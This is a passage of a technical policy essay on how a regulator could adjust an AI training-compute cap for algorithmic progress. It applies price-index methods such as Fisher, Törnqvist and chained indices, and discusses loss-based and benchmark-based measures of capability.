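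Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would be more effective than the usual threefold estimate suggests, and that the case for also restricting research is weaker. A cap might also slow discovery. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that depends on scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers without access to large runs may overlook it. But this reasoning assumes that future innovations will depend on scale as past ones did. It is also weaker for a cap of 10^25 FLOP than for a much lower one, because developers could still run large experiments.

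### Base periods in price statistics

In price statistics, "base year" can refer to three different periods. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* distinguishes the period that supplies the old prices, the period that supplies the spending weights and the period in which the index equals 100. The choice of the third affects only presentation, because rescaling an index doesn't change the ratio between any two of its values. A regulator could likewise set A to 1 in any year, as long as the cap is expressed in that year's terms.

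The period that supplies the old prices matters more. For an index that a statistical office rarely updates, the IMF prefers a whole year to a single month, when some seasonal goods may be missing or unusually expensive. Model releases can cause a similar problem. If the base date had fallen in the month between the releases of Grok 4 and GPT-5, the fivefold gap in their training compute could have raised the index to 5 within weeks and cut the example cap to 2×10^24 FLOP.

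Konüs's index also depends on which standard of living it holds fixed. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) explains that the two natural choices are the household's standard of living in the base period and its standard now. For a compute cap, the equivalent choice is between the performance that the limit allowed at first and the performance that the same amount of compute would achieve today.

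The choice makes no difference in one special case. Pollak (1975), in *The Intertemporal Cost of Living Index*, notes that the index is the same for every standard of living if and only if preferences are homothetic, meaning that richer households facing the same prices buy more of the same goods in the same proportions. According to *Re-examining the Cost-of-Living Index and the Biases of Price Indices*, a US Commerce Department paper, all known household budget studies contradict this assumption. For compute, the corresponding case is α = β. The LSTM and mixture-of-experts results suggest that this equality does not hold for at least some of the largest past improvements.

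An example from economic history shows how much the base year can matter. In 1951 the economist Alexander Gerschenkron calculated that American machinery output grew about fifteenfold between 1899 and 1939 at 1899 prices, but only doubled at 1939 prices. Dikhanov (1999), in *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*, quotes Gerschenkron's objection that averaging the two figures would disguise a real difference.

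The objection applies to the earlier example, where the geometric mean of the gains at 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP is 25, which would put the cap at 4×10^23 FLOP. A developer at that cap could match an old-method run of about 3.2×10^25 FLOP, three times the original limit. The cap is too loose because the average includes the gain at 10^21 FLOP, when only the gain at 10^25 FLOP, the original limit, is relevant.

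### The performance that the cap first allowed

The purpose of an index can determine which base to use. In Pollak's example, a government setting cost-of-living allowances for American diplomats in Paris and Tokyo should compare prices there by American tastes. A recalibrated cap is meant to keep developers at the performance that the original cap allowed, which suggests using the gain at that performance, f(T(0)). The table compares this choice with two alternatives, using the earlier illustration in which f grows as C^0.2.

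| Performance at which the regulator measures the gain | Gain | Recalibrated cap (FLOP) | Old-method compute that a run at the cap would match (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method with 10^21 FLOP | 10 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Old method with 10^25 FLOP (the original limit) | 63 | 1.6×10^23 | 10^25 |
| New method with 10^25 FLOP | 178 | 5.6×10^22 | 2.7×10^24 |

Only the middle row keeps the cap as strict as it was. In the last row, the regulator measures the gain at the performance the new method reaches with 10^25 FLOP. The old method would need 1.8×10^27 FLOP to match that performance, so the gain is 178-fold, and the resulting cap is nearly three times too low.

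The current-period gain is still useful for measuring how far a run exceeds the original limit. A new-method run of 10^25 FLOP exceeds it 178-fold, and multiplying the run's compute by the index of 63 would understate this by a factor of almost three. A regulator can use the index to determine whether a run complies, but not to measure the size of a violation whenever the gain depends on scale.

Another advantage of base-year performance is that the old method can certainly reach it. Larsen describes a case where LSTMs stop improving on some test, so a very large transformer may appear to offer a millionfold gain in effective compute even though it is only slightly more capable. If the old method never reaches the transformer's score, the gain has no finite value.

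As in the AlexNet comparison, nobody has to retrain a model with the old method, but the regulator needs a record of what a well-tuned run at the cap achieved in the base year. This record is easy to make when the cap takes effect, unless no developer trained a model near the cap that year or the only one who did tuned it badly. The regulator would then have to extrapolate q₀ from smaller runs, which is less reliable than measuring it directly.

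An agreement with more than one threshold needs a separate gain for each. In the illustration, the gains at the MIRI draft's two thresholds, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, are 40 and 16, so the thresholds should fall to 2.5×10^22 and 6.3×10^20 FLOP. If the regulator divided both thresholds by 40, the monitoring threshold would drop to 2.5×10^20 FLOP, and developers would need approval for runs that the original agreement did not regulate.

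## Fixed-base and chained indices

The base-year record for a cap will normally contain results on several tests, and the compute needed to match them falls at different rates. The regulator has to choose how to average these gains into one number. It also has to choose between a fixed-base index, which compares every year directly with the base year, and a chained index, which multiplies together year-to-year comparisons. Either choice can change the example cap by a factor of two or more.

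### Averaging unequal gains

For test i, let g_i = c_i(0)/c_i(t), the compute that base-year methods needed for the base-year score divided by the compute that year-t methods need for the same score. Let s_i(0) and s_i(t) be the weights of the test in the two years, with each year's weights adding up to 1. Price statisticians mostly use four formulas, named after the economists who proposed them. An efficiency index is the reciprocal of a price index, so for compute they become:

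- Laspeyres: A = 1 / Σ [s_i(0)/g_i]
- Paasche: A = Σ [s_i(t) × g_i]
- Fisher: A = the square root of (Laspeyres × Paasche)
- Törnqvist: A = Π g_i^w_i, where w_i is the average of s_i(0) and s_i(t)

Suppose the basket has two tests, coding and chemistry, each weighted one half in both years. Over three years, the compute needed to reach the coding score falls tenfold, and the compute needed to reach the chemistry score falls twofold.

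| Formula | Calculation | A | Example cap after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/2) | 3.3 | 3.0×10^24 |
| Fisher | √(3.3 × 6) | 4.5 | 2.2×10^24 |
| Törnqvist | 10^0.5 × 2^0.5 | 4.5 | 2.2×10^24 |
| Paasche | 0.5×10 + 0.5×2 | 6 | 1.7×10^24 |

The Laspeyres cap is the compute needed to produce the old basket with new methods. If half of the original 10^25 FLOP went to each skill, the coding half would now take 5×10^23 FLOP and the chemistry half 2.5×10^24, for a total of 3.0×10^24. The Paasche calculation starts from the new basket. A run of 1.7×10^24 FLOP, divided equally between the two skills, would have taken 10^25 FLOP with the old methods.

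Diewert and Shimizu (2025) point out in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* that the Laspeyres and Paasche indices are equally plausible but generally give different results, and therefore recommend an evenly weighted average of the two. They prefer Fisher's geometric mean because it passes the time reversal test, which requires an index calculated backwards to be the reciprocal of the index calculated forwards. The arithmetic mean fails this test.

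A plain average of the gains, which is what the Paasche formula amounts to here, can also show a false improvement when chained. Gains of 10 and 2 average 6. If both requirements then returned to their old levels, the gains would be 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3. The chained index would be 6 times 0.3, or 1.8, showing an 80% improvement when nothing had improved. Irving Fisher proved in 1922 that the unweighted average of price ratios has an upward bias and urged statistical agencies not to use it. In an efficiency index, the same bias would make the cap too strict.

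The IMF recommends Fisher, Törnqvist or the similar Walsh formula as the target for a consumer price index. Part of its argument is that households switch to cheaper goods, so Laspeyres overstates the rise in their cost of living and Paasche understates it. A regulator who assigns the weights by judgement can't use that part of the argument, but Fisher and Törnqvist still have the advantage of passing the time reversal test.

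### Computer prices and the US change of 1996

Until 1996, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculated real output by valuing each year's production at the prices of one base year. This became increasingly misleading as computers got cheaper, because the BEA was still valuing the fast-growing output of computers at the old, high prices. *Chain-weighting* (Steindel 1995) reports that computer prices fell by an average of 11% a year between 1985 and 1995, while real spending on computers grew by 21% a year.

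In Steindel's two-product example, potato chip production rises from 10,000 to 13,000 bags between 1977 and 1992, and the price of a bag rises from $2.00 to $3.50. Computer production rises from one to eight, and the price of a computer falls from $10,000 to $1,250. Total output grows by 253% at 1977 prices but by only 53% at 1992 prices.

The choice of base year also had a large effect on the official figures. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, recalculated US growth for 1998 with different base years. The economy grew by 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. The BEA had dealt with this by moving the base year forward about every five years, but each move changed past growth rates. The move from 1982 to 1987 alone cut average growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points. Landefeld and Parker (1997), in *BEA's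 Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, add that a newer base year improves recent figures but makes older ones less accurate, because its prices are further from those of the earlier period.

In 1996 the BEA switched to a chained Fisher index. It now calculates growth between each pair of consecutive years using both years' prices, then multiplies the annual results together. A simplified version of this method, with five-year links, gives growth of 108% in Steindel's example. The main drawback is that the chained components of output no longer add up to the total, but this would matter little for a cap because a cap is a single number.

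For compute, outdated weights cause an error in the opposite direction. The BEA was measuring quantities, and old prices gave too much weight to the products whose output grew fastest. A fixed-base Laspeyres index of compute requirements gives ever less weight to the skill whose requirement falls fastest. If the tenfold and twofold falls happened every year for three years, the total gains would be 1,000 and 8. The gain on the fixed-base index would be only about 16, because chemistry would account for almost all the compute still needed for the old basket.

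| Formula | A, fixed base | Example cap (FLOP) | A, chained yearly | Example cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 16 | 6.3×10^23 | 37 | 2.7×10^23 |
| Fisher or Törnqvist | 89 | 1.1×10^23 | 89 | 1.1×10^23 |
| Paasche | 504 | 2.0×10^22 | 216 | 4.6×10^22 |

In the chained columns, the regulator resets both weights to one half each year. Chaining reduces the gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche caps from a factor of 32 to about 6. It does not change the Fisher and Törnqvist results, which here are the geometric mean of the two gains.

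### Other reasons for chaining

The 2004 edition of the consumer price index manual, published by the IMF and its partner bodies, recommended chaining monthly indices for three reasons, which Diewert (2021) sets out in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*. Chaining narrows the gap when prices and quantities move smoothly. Neighbouring months have more seasonal goods in common than distant ones. And in many economies, 2 or 3% of the products in the sample disappear every month, so only a third to a half of the original products would remain after three years.

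AI tests go out of use when nearly every new model gets full marks or when the questions leak into training data. Statistical offices have long replaced their baskets for similar reasons. Joseph Lowe, who described a fixed-basket index in detail in 1823, suggested replacing the basket every five years, and the IMF still prefers that weights be updated at least that often. For national accounts, the IMF's *Quarterly National Accounts Manual* (2018) calls annual chained indices superior to fixed-base ones because their weights reflect current conditions and changing the base year doesn't force large revisions.

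### Chain drift

When prices rise and fall instead of following a trend, a chained index may not return to its starting value even though every price does. Statisticians call this chain drift. Diewert illustrates it with two products that both cost 1 at first. In the second period, one product goes on sale at half price and shoppers buy 5,000 units instead of the usual 10. In the third, its price returns to 1, but shoppers have stocked up and buy only one unit. In the fourth, sales return to 10 units.

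In the final period, all prices and quantities equal those of the first period, so the index should be 1. The chained Laspeyres index is 1.872 and the chained Paasche index is 0.512. Even the chained Fisher and Törnqvist indices end slightly low, at 0.979 and 0.972. The fixed-base Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indices all return to exactly 1.

Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009), in *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, found much larger drift in real sales records, which covered 65 weeks and more than 100 supermarkets in an Australian city. For toilet paper, a Laspeyres price index rose 6.7% when chained quarterly and 11,855% when chained weekly. The Fisher index drifted less, but it still rose 0.4% with quarterly links and fell 20% with weekly ones.

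Unlike supermarket prices, the least compute needed for a result can't rise as long as developers can still use the old methods and data. But estimates of it can rise, because researchers infer them from a few models with noisy scores. Suppose nothing changes for two years, but measurement error makes the gain look like 2 for coding and ½ for chemistry in the first year, and the reverse in the second.

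With equal weights, the chained Paasche index is 1.25 × 1.25, or 1.56, which would lower the example cap to 6.4×10^24 FLOP without justification. The chained Laspeyres index is 0.64, which would raise the cap to 1.56×10^25 FLOP. The chained Törnqvist index stays at 1, and all four formulas give 1 when applied directly to the first and last years.

The Törnqvist index gives this result because its weights are constant. If the regulator decided after the first year that coding was more dangerous, and coding had an average weight of 80% in the second link, the chained index would fall to 0.66 and the cap would rise to 1.5×10^25 FLOP. The higher weight would apply to the second year's error but not to the first year's, so the two errors would no longer cancel.

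An index with fewer links has fewer places for such errors to enter. The fivefold gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 suggests that monthly links would behave more like the weekly supermarket data than like annual price statistics.

Ivancic and colleagues suggest a remedy called a multilateral index. It compares two dates using every date in the data as the base in turn, then takes the geometric mean of the results. The index has no chain drift and still uses products that appear in only some of the periods. However, each new month of data changes the earlier figures, whereas a consumer price index is by tradition never revised. Ivancic and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the index over only the latest 13 months and using its last monthly change to extend the published series.

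### Linking gains that depend on scale

The compute-equivalent gain f(C) of a new method can depend on C, the compute used with the old method, so a regulator who chains these gains has to measure each link at the right scale. Otherwise the cap can be set wrongly, a problem with no close parallel in chained indices of shop prices.

Suppose method B replaces method A and method D later replaces B (the letters here stand for methods, not for the index). By definition, B matches a run of A with compute C by using

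C/f_AB(C)

This is the amount that D then has to improve on. D matches it with that amount divided by f_BD(C/f_AB(C)). Dividing the original C by what D needs gives the gain from A to D:

f_AD(C) = f_AB(C) × f_BD(C/f_AB(C))

The rule follows from Gundlach and colleagues' definition of f. For a cap, it means the regulator should measure the first gain at the original cap and the second at the cap recalibrated for the first gain.

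A more obvious approach would be to measure each gain on the year's largest training run, since those runs attract the most attention and best show what the new method can do. In the earlier illustration, f_AB is 63 at 10^25 FLOP and 100 at 10^26. Before the regulator recalibrates the cap, a developer trains a model using method B and 10^24 FLOP, well within the original limit. Method A would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, so the gain measured on this run is 100. Method D then brings a further gain of 3 at every scale.

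| Where the regulator measures the first link | Chained gain | Recalibrated cap (FLOP) | Method-A compute that a run at the cap would match (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original limit | 63 × 3 = 189 | 5.3×10^22 | 10^25 |
| On the largest run | 100 × 3 = 300 | 3.3×10^22 | 5.6×10^24 |

Measuring the first link on the largest run makes the cap about 1.6 times too strict. Both links are accurate, but their product, 300, is the gain at the largest run's performance. The cap should use the gain at the performance it first allowed, which is 189.

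Measuring every link at the original limit would also be wrong. Suppose f_BD grows as C^0.1 and equals 3 at 1.6×10^23 FLOP, the cap after the first link. At the original limit of 10^25 FLOP, it would be 4.5. The chained gain would be 286 and the cap 3.5×10^22 FLOP, almost as low as in the second row of the table.

The error grows quickly if the largest runs keep getting larger, as they might in countries outside the agreement. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Suppose the largest runs grow fourfold a year from 10^25 FLOP, the compute needed for base-year performance falls threefold a year, and the gain from each new method grows only as C^0.05. The gap between the scale at which the regulator measures and the scale that matters widens twelvefold a year. After three years, the chained index is 39 instead of 27, and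 the example cap is 2.6×10^23 FLOP instead of 3.7×10^23. After ten years, the cap is about 270 times too low.

If every developer complies with an accurately recalibrated cap, the problem mostly disappears, because the largest legal runs are then close to the scale at which the regulator should measure the next link.

### Multiplying innovations one at a time

Researchers also multiply gains to estimate the combined effect of several innovations. Multiplying Gundlach and colleagues' separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined changes gave 7.9-fold. They saw the same pattern when they reverted only four components of a transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold.

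They suggest an analogy with cars. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might perform far worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't suit the newer parts. Replacing one modern part at a time with its older version therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed. AI has similar mismatches. The optimiser Adam makes transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

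These results don't show that chaining itself exaggerates progress. Suppose reaching a given performance takes 10 units of compute with an old recipe, 8 with either of two innovations and 4 with both. Removing either innovation from the final recipe doubles the compute needed, which suggests a total gain of 2 × 2 = 4. A chain follows the order of adoption, so the first innovation cuts the compute from 10 to 8, a gain of 1.25, and the second cuts it from 8 to 4, a gain of 2. Their product is 2.5, the true gain. The first calculation overstates the gain because it measures both innovations against the final recipe.

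A regulator could therefore chain the complete recipes that developers used each year, but should not multiply published gains for separate techniques. The size of the resulting error is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues took the combined figures from scaling curves fitted to many runs. When they used individual training curves, the 7.9 became 5.9, further from the prediction, but the 1.33 became 2.7, much closer to it. The comparison also used very small models, whose performance a transformer reaches at about 10^15 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude below the example cap.

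### When to use each kind of index

For a single test, a chain with every link at the base-year score gives the same answer as a direct comparison:

c(q₀, 0)/c(q₀, 1) × c(q₀, 1)/c(q₀, 2) = c(q₀, 0)/c(q₀, 2)

The year-one requirement cancels, along with any error in it, if the regulator uses the same estimate in both links. If the regulator estimates it again for the second link, perhaps from different models, the errors no longer cancel and each link adds more error.

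A fixed base is therefore better as long as the base-year tests still work and someone can train models that perform close to the base-year level. It directly measures what the regulator wants to know, and errors in intermediate years cannot affect it. When there are several tests, a Törnqvist formula with constant weights also prevents a slowly improving skill from coming to dominate the index, as can happen with a Laspeyres formula.

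The regulator needs a chained index when it has to replace tests or change their weights. It can link the old and new tests using the method the IMF describes for consumer prices, in which a statistical office collects prices for both the old and new baskets during an overlap year. The regulator would take models that just reach the base-year score on the old test, run them on the new one and use their results as the new target. This works well if those models score about equally on the new test. If they don't, the choice of model affects the target and every later link.

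The regulator can still occasionally compare the current year directly with the base year. It would need to keep some of the original questions secret so their answers don't end up in training data. Developers or the regulator would then train a model at the recalibrated cap with the best current methods and test it on those questions. A score above the base-year result would mean that the cap was too loose, while a lower score from a well-tuned run would suggest that it was too strict.

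The economist Correa Walsh proposed a formal version of this check in 1901. Statisticians multiply all the links, including a final link from the last period directly back to the first, and see whether the product is 1. In the example with methods A, B and D, the faulty chain gives 300 and the direct link back gives 1/189, so the product is 1.59 and the chain overstates the gain by 59%.

If the result isn't 1, the regulator can look for the cause by recalculating the chain with constant weights. If the product returns to 1, the changes in weights caused the drift. If it doesn't, the regulator can remeasure the links at the base-year performance, which would remove an error of scale but not one caused by noisy scores.

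## Choosing the basket and its weights

To use the averaging formulas, a regulator must already have chosen the tests and their weights, and must be able to tell when a new model performs as well as an old one. A loss-based index treats two models as equivalent when they predict text equally well, and a capability-based index does so when they score equally on a set of tasks. Both kinds of index need a basket, but the choice is easy to miss in a loss-based index because the basket is the text used to measure loss.

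### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6. Cross-entropy loss is the average over the n tokens of a held-out text, one that the model did not see in training:

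loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats the two measures as equivalent, since each can be calculated from the other. He wants to use them to compare models from different developers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, because developers measure it on the raw pretrained model.

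Models with equal loss can differ in accuracy, and a more accurate model can have a higher loss. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%. Its average loss is 0.50. A newer model is right 90% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.9%. Its loss on each mistake is 6.9, so its average loss is 0.69. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) concludes more generally that a more confident model achieves better perplexity only if its accuracy rises to match.

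### Tokenizers and bits per byte

The loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the rule that splits text into tokens. If a tokenizer splits the same passage into more tokens, the model makes more predictions, but each one is easier on average. The model's loss per token is therefore lower even if it predicts the passage as a whole no better.

In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy measured the effect on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Mixtral 8x7B used 13.8% more tokens for the articles than the Llama 3 models did. When Taylor and McCoy spread Mixtral's total loss over Llama 3's token count, its perplexity rose from 4.10 to 4.99. The correction moved Mixtral from ahead of Gemma 3 27B to slightly behind it, because Gemma's perplexity rose only from 4.74 to 4.90.

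Another remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. The table compares two models on the same 1,000-byte passage.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 | 2.4 |
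| Total loss | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model Y has the higher loss per token but predicts the passage better.

Small differences in loss matter because they correspond to large differences in compute. Suppose base-year methods reach a loss per token of 2.0 with 10^25 FLOP. Of that loss, 1.7 is irreducible, and the remaining 0.3 shrinks with compute C as C^(-0.1). A developer then switches to a tokenizer that produces 1% more tokens and changes nothing else. The developer can now reach a loss per token of 2.0 with 5.2×10^24 FLOP. A regulator who compared losses per token would almost halve the example cap, although no method had improved.

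Pachocki's proposal ran into this problem at once. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity look lower. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. They are right if someone runs both models on the same text, but adjusting published figures is much harder because, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

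### The held-out text and the floor

Bits per byte is a fair way to compare two models only when both are scored on the same text. Most English letters take one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so a model's score on a Chinese text is hard to compare with another model's score on an English one.

The held-out text is also a basket, in which each subject's weight is its share of the bytes. Suppose a model's loss on chemistry papers falls from 0.9 to 0.6 bits per byte and its loss on ordinary web pages stays at 0.9. If chemistry makes up a tenth of the text, the average falls to 0.87. If chemistry makes up half, it falls to 0.75. A regulator who samples the web at random gives chemistry a very small weight, perhaps without meaning to.

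The average loss is noisy when the text is short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. In the tokenizer example, a 1% error in the loss changes the implied compute by a factor of about two.

The floor is a problem because nobody can observe it. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses of models they have trained, and the estimate depends on the text and the tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69 per token for their data, while Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 for theirs.

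Suppose the regulator knows that a base-year run had a loss of 2.0, and how quickly loss was falling with compute at that point. A floor of 1.7 with an exponent of 0.1 fits both facts, and so does a floor of 1.5 with an exponent of 0.06. Reaching a loss of 1.95 would take 6.2 times as much compute on the first curve and 5.8 times as much on the second. For a loss of 1.8, the factors are about 59,000 and 5,000. The choice of floor therefore matters more the further a new model's loss is below the base-year loss, and makes no difference if the two losses are equal.

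### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A capability-based index has to combine results from tests run on different models at different times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, does this with item response theory, a method educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model m has an ability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

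score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with ability. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

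Models that took different tests can still be comparable if a third model links them. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1:

1. Model X scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
2. Model Y scores 88% on the easy benchmark. Solving the formula for ability puts Y 20 points above X.
3. Model Y scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above Y.
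4. Model Z scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so Z is 10 points above Y and 30 above X.

X and Z never took the same test. In practice nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the observed scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

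*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses item response theory to estimate difficulty. Averaging the failure rates on each test would be simpler, but it would make a test look hard if only weak models had taken it. The paper applies the theory to individual questions. Question-level results are often unavailable, so the ECI uses each model's average score on a whole benchmark instead.

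The method's biggest assumption is that one number describes a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, than its ability number predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. A regulator who relied on one number would treat two models with the same score as equivalent, even if one was much better at attacking computer systems.

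### Saturated and replaced benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 98.5% and one 30 points above should score 99.8%. A few flawed questions could hide that difference. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

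Many benchmarks also have a practical maximum below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the attack the test requires. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore counts 65% as a perfect score. Multiple-choice tests need a similar correction at the bottom of the scale. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average, so a raw score of 62.5% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

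The same analysis shows how saturated benchmarks can mislead. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at first seemed about as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because some early comparisons used a weaker version of the model and scores on many benchmarks were close to the maximum. Newer, harder tests, including ExploitGym, then revealed a large gap. Until those tests appeared, a capability-based index would have missed much of the improvement, leaving the cap too loose.

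A new benchmark can be added to the ECI once enough models have taken both it and some older ones, without an overlap year like the one in a price index. But the first estimates are unreliable, because most models score near zero on a new, hard test. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Later results correct the estimate and can shift the scores of models whose own results have not changed, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains.

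### Turning index points into compute

A cap is a number of operations, so a regulator who finds that models have gained 15 points still has to work out what those points are worth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the rate at about 6.5 ECI points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute. A gain of ΔECI points is then worth a factor of

e^(ΔECI/6.5)

The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to a factor of 22. If a run of 10^25 FLOP in year three scored 15 points more than a base-year run of the same size, the efficiency index would be 10 and the example cap would fall to 10^24 FLOP.

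The rate of 6.5 points is uncertain. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, a 2.7-fold increase in compute added an average of 0.168 units across the Llama model families. GPT-5 scored 0.68 to 0.84 units higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the Sonnet release. Rescaling that gap to 20 points gives a rate of only 4 to 5 points per 2.7-fold increase in compute. This conversion is rough because Epoch has since refitted the index. At 4.5 points, the same 15-point gain would give an efficiency index of 28 and a cap of 3.6×10^23 FLOP, just over a third of the cap at 6.5 points.

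The regulator also has to take the points and the conversion rate from the same version of the index. The two anchor models are always 20 points apart, so if new data showed a larger real difference between them, each point would represent a larger improvement. An old rate would then give the wrong factor.

Both rates assume that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, which the evidence on transformers contradicts. The regulator can avoid converting points to compute by looking for the least compute that current models need to reach the base-year ECI score. Errors in the scores still matter, because if 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold change in compute, a 3-point error in a model's score changes the implied compute by a factor of 1.6.

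### What the weights mean

The weights in an efficiency index represent how far the cap should fall when a skill takes less compute to train, whereas those in a price index are shares of household spending. With the Törnqvist formula and a constant weight w, a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a skill divides the cap by 10^w. The cap therefore falls by about 11% if the skill's weight is 5%, and by about 84% if it is 80%.

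Equal weights are the easiest to defend against accusations of favouritism, and anyone can check the calculation. But the weight each subject receives then depends on how testers divide up the tests. If someone splits a benchmark in two, its subject counts twice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same flaw. In Epoch's cyber index, the four difficulty levels of one set of hacking challenges from the UK's AI Security Institute count as four benchmarks, while Cybench, which also covers a range of difficulties, counts as one.

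Weights based on use are the closest equivalent to the household spending shares in a consumer price index. Developers could report what share of requests involves writing, coding or chemistry, and the regulator could update the weights every year. These weights would suit an index of what AI does for its users. In a safety cap, however, they would give almost no weight to skill at cyberattacks, however much damage it could do, because almost nobody asks for help with one.

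A regulator worried about sudden job losses might prefer to weight skills by economic value, for instance by the wages paid for the work each skill could replace. Epoch AI already looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Wage data exist, unlike data on danger, but weighting by wages would give accounting a large weight and handling pathogens a small one.

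Weighting each skill by its contribution to danger fits a safety cap best, because it ties the cap to the harm the cap is meant to prevent. The regulator would ask experts how much expected harm would rise if one skill improved and the others did not. It could not check their answers against survey or market data. Governments would also have reason to argue over the answers, since each weight affects what their developers may build.

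The weights can also come from the data. The ECI gives more weight to benchmarks that "carry the most signal". Under its formula, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated ability grows roughly with the square of its slope. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much for a model scoring 50% on both. A benchmark's influence shrinks as the model's score approaches 0 or 100%, so the weights differ from model to model. This reduces the effect of uninformative tests without anyone having to judge each test's importance. But the formula favours tests that are informative about general ability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, so the index could miss a model specialised in cyberattacks, which a regulator would want to catch.

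### General and risk-centred baskets

Suppose that over three years the compute needed to match base-year performance falls 10-fold for everyday writing, 30-fold for software engineering and 100-fold for developing software exploits. The table applies the Törnqvist formula to these figures with four sets of invented weights.

| Basis of the weights | Writing | Software | Exploits | Efficiency index | Example cap (FLOP) |
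|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 70% | 25% | 5% | 15 | 6.8×10^23 |
| Economic value | 30% | 65% | 5% | 23 | 4.4×10^23 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 31 | 3.2×10^23 |
| Danger | 5% | 15% | 80% | 74 | 1.3×10^23 |

The danger-weighted cap is one-fifth of the use-weighted cap. Under the use-weighted cap, a developer could build a model as good at exploits as one trained with 6.8×10^25 FLOP in the base year, almost seven times the original limit. Even the danger-weighted cap is slightly too loose for exploits, because the other skills' smaller gains lower the average. A regulator who wants no dangerous skill to exceed its base-year level would have to base the cap on the skill with the largest gain, which here means a cap of 10^23 FLOP.

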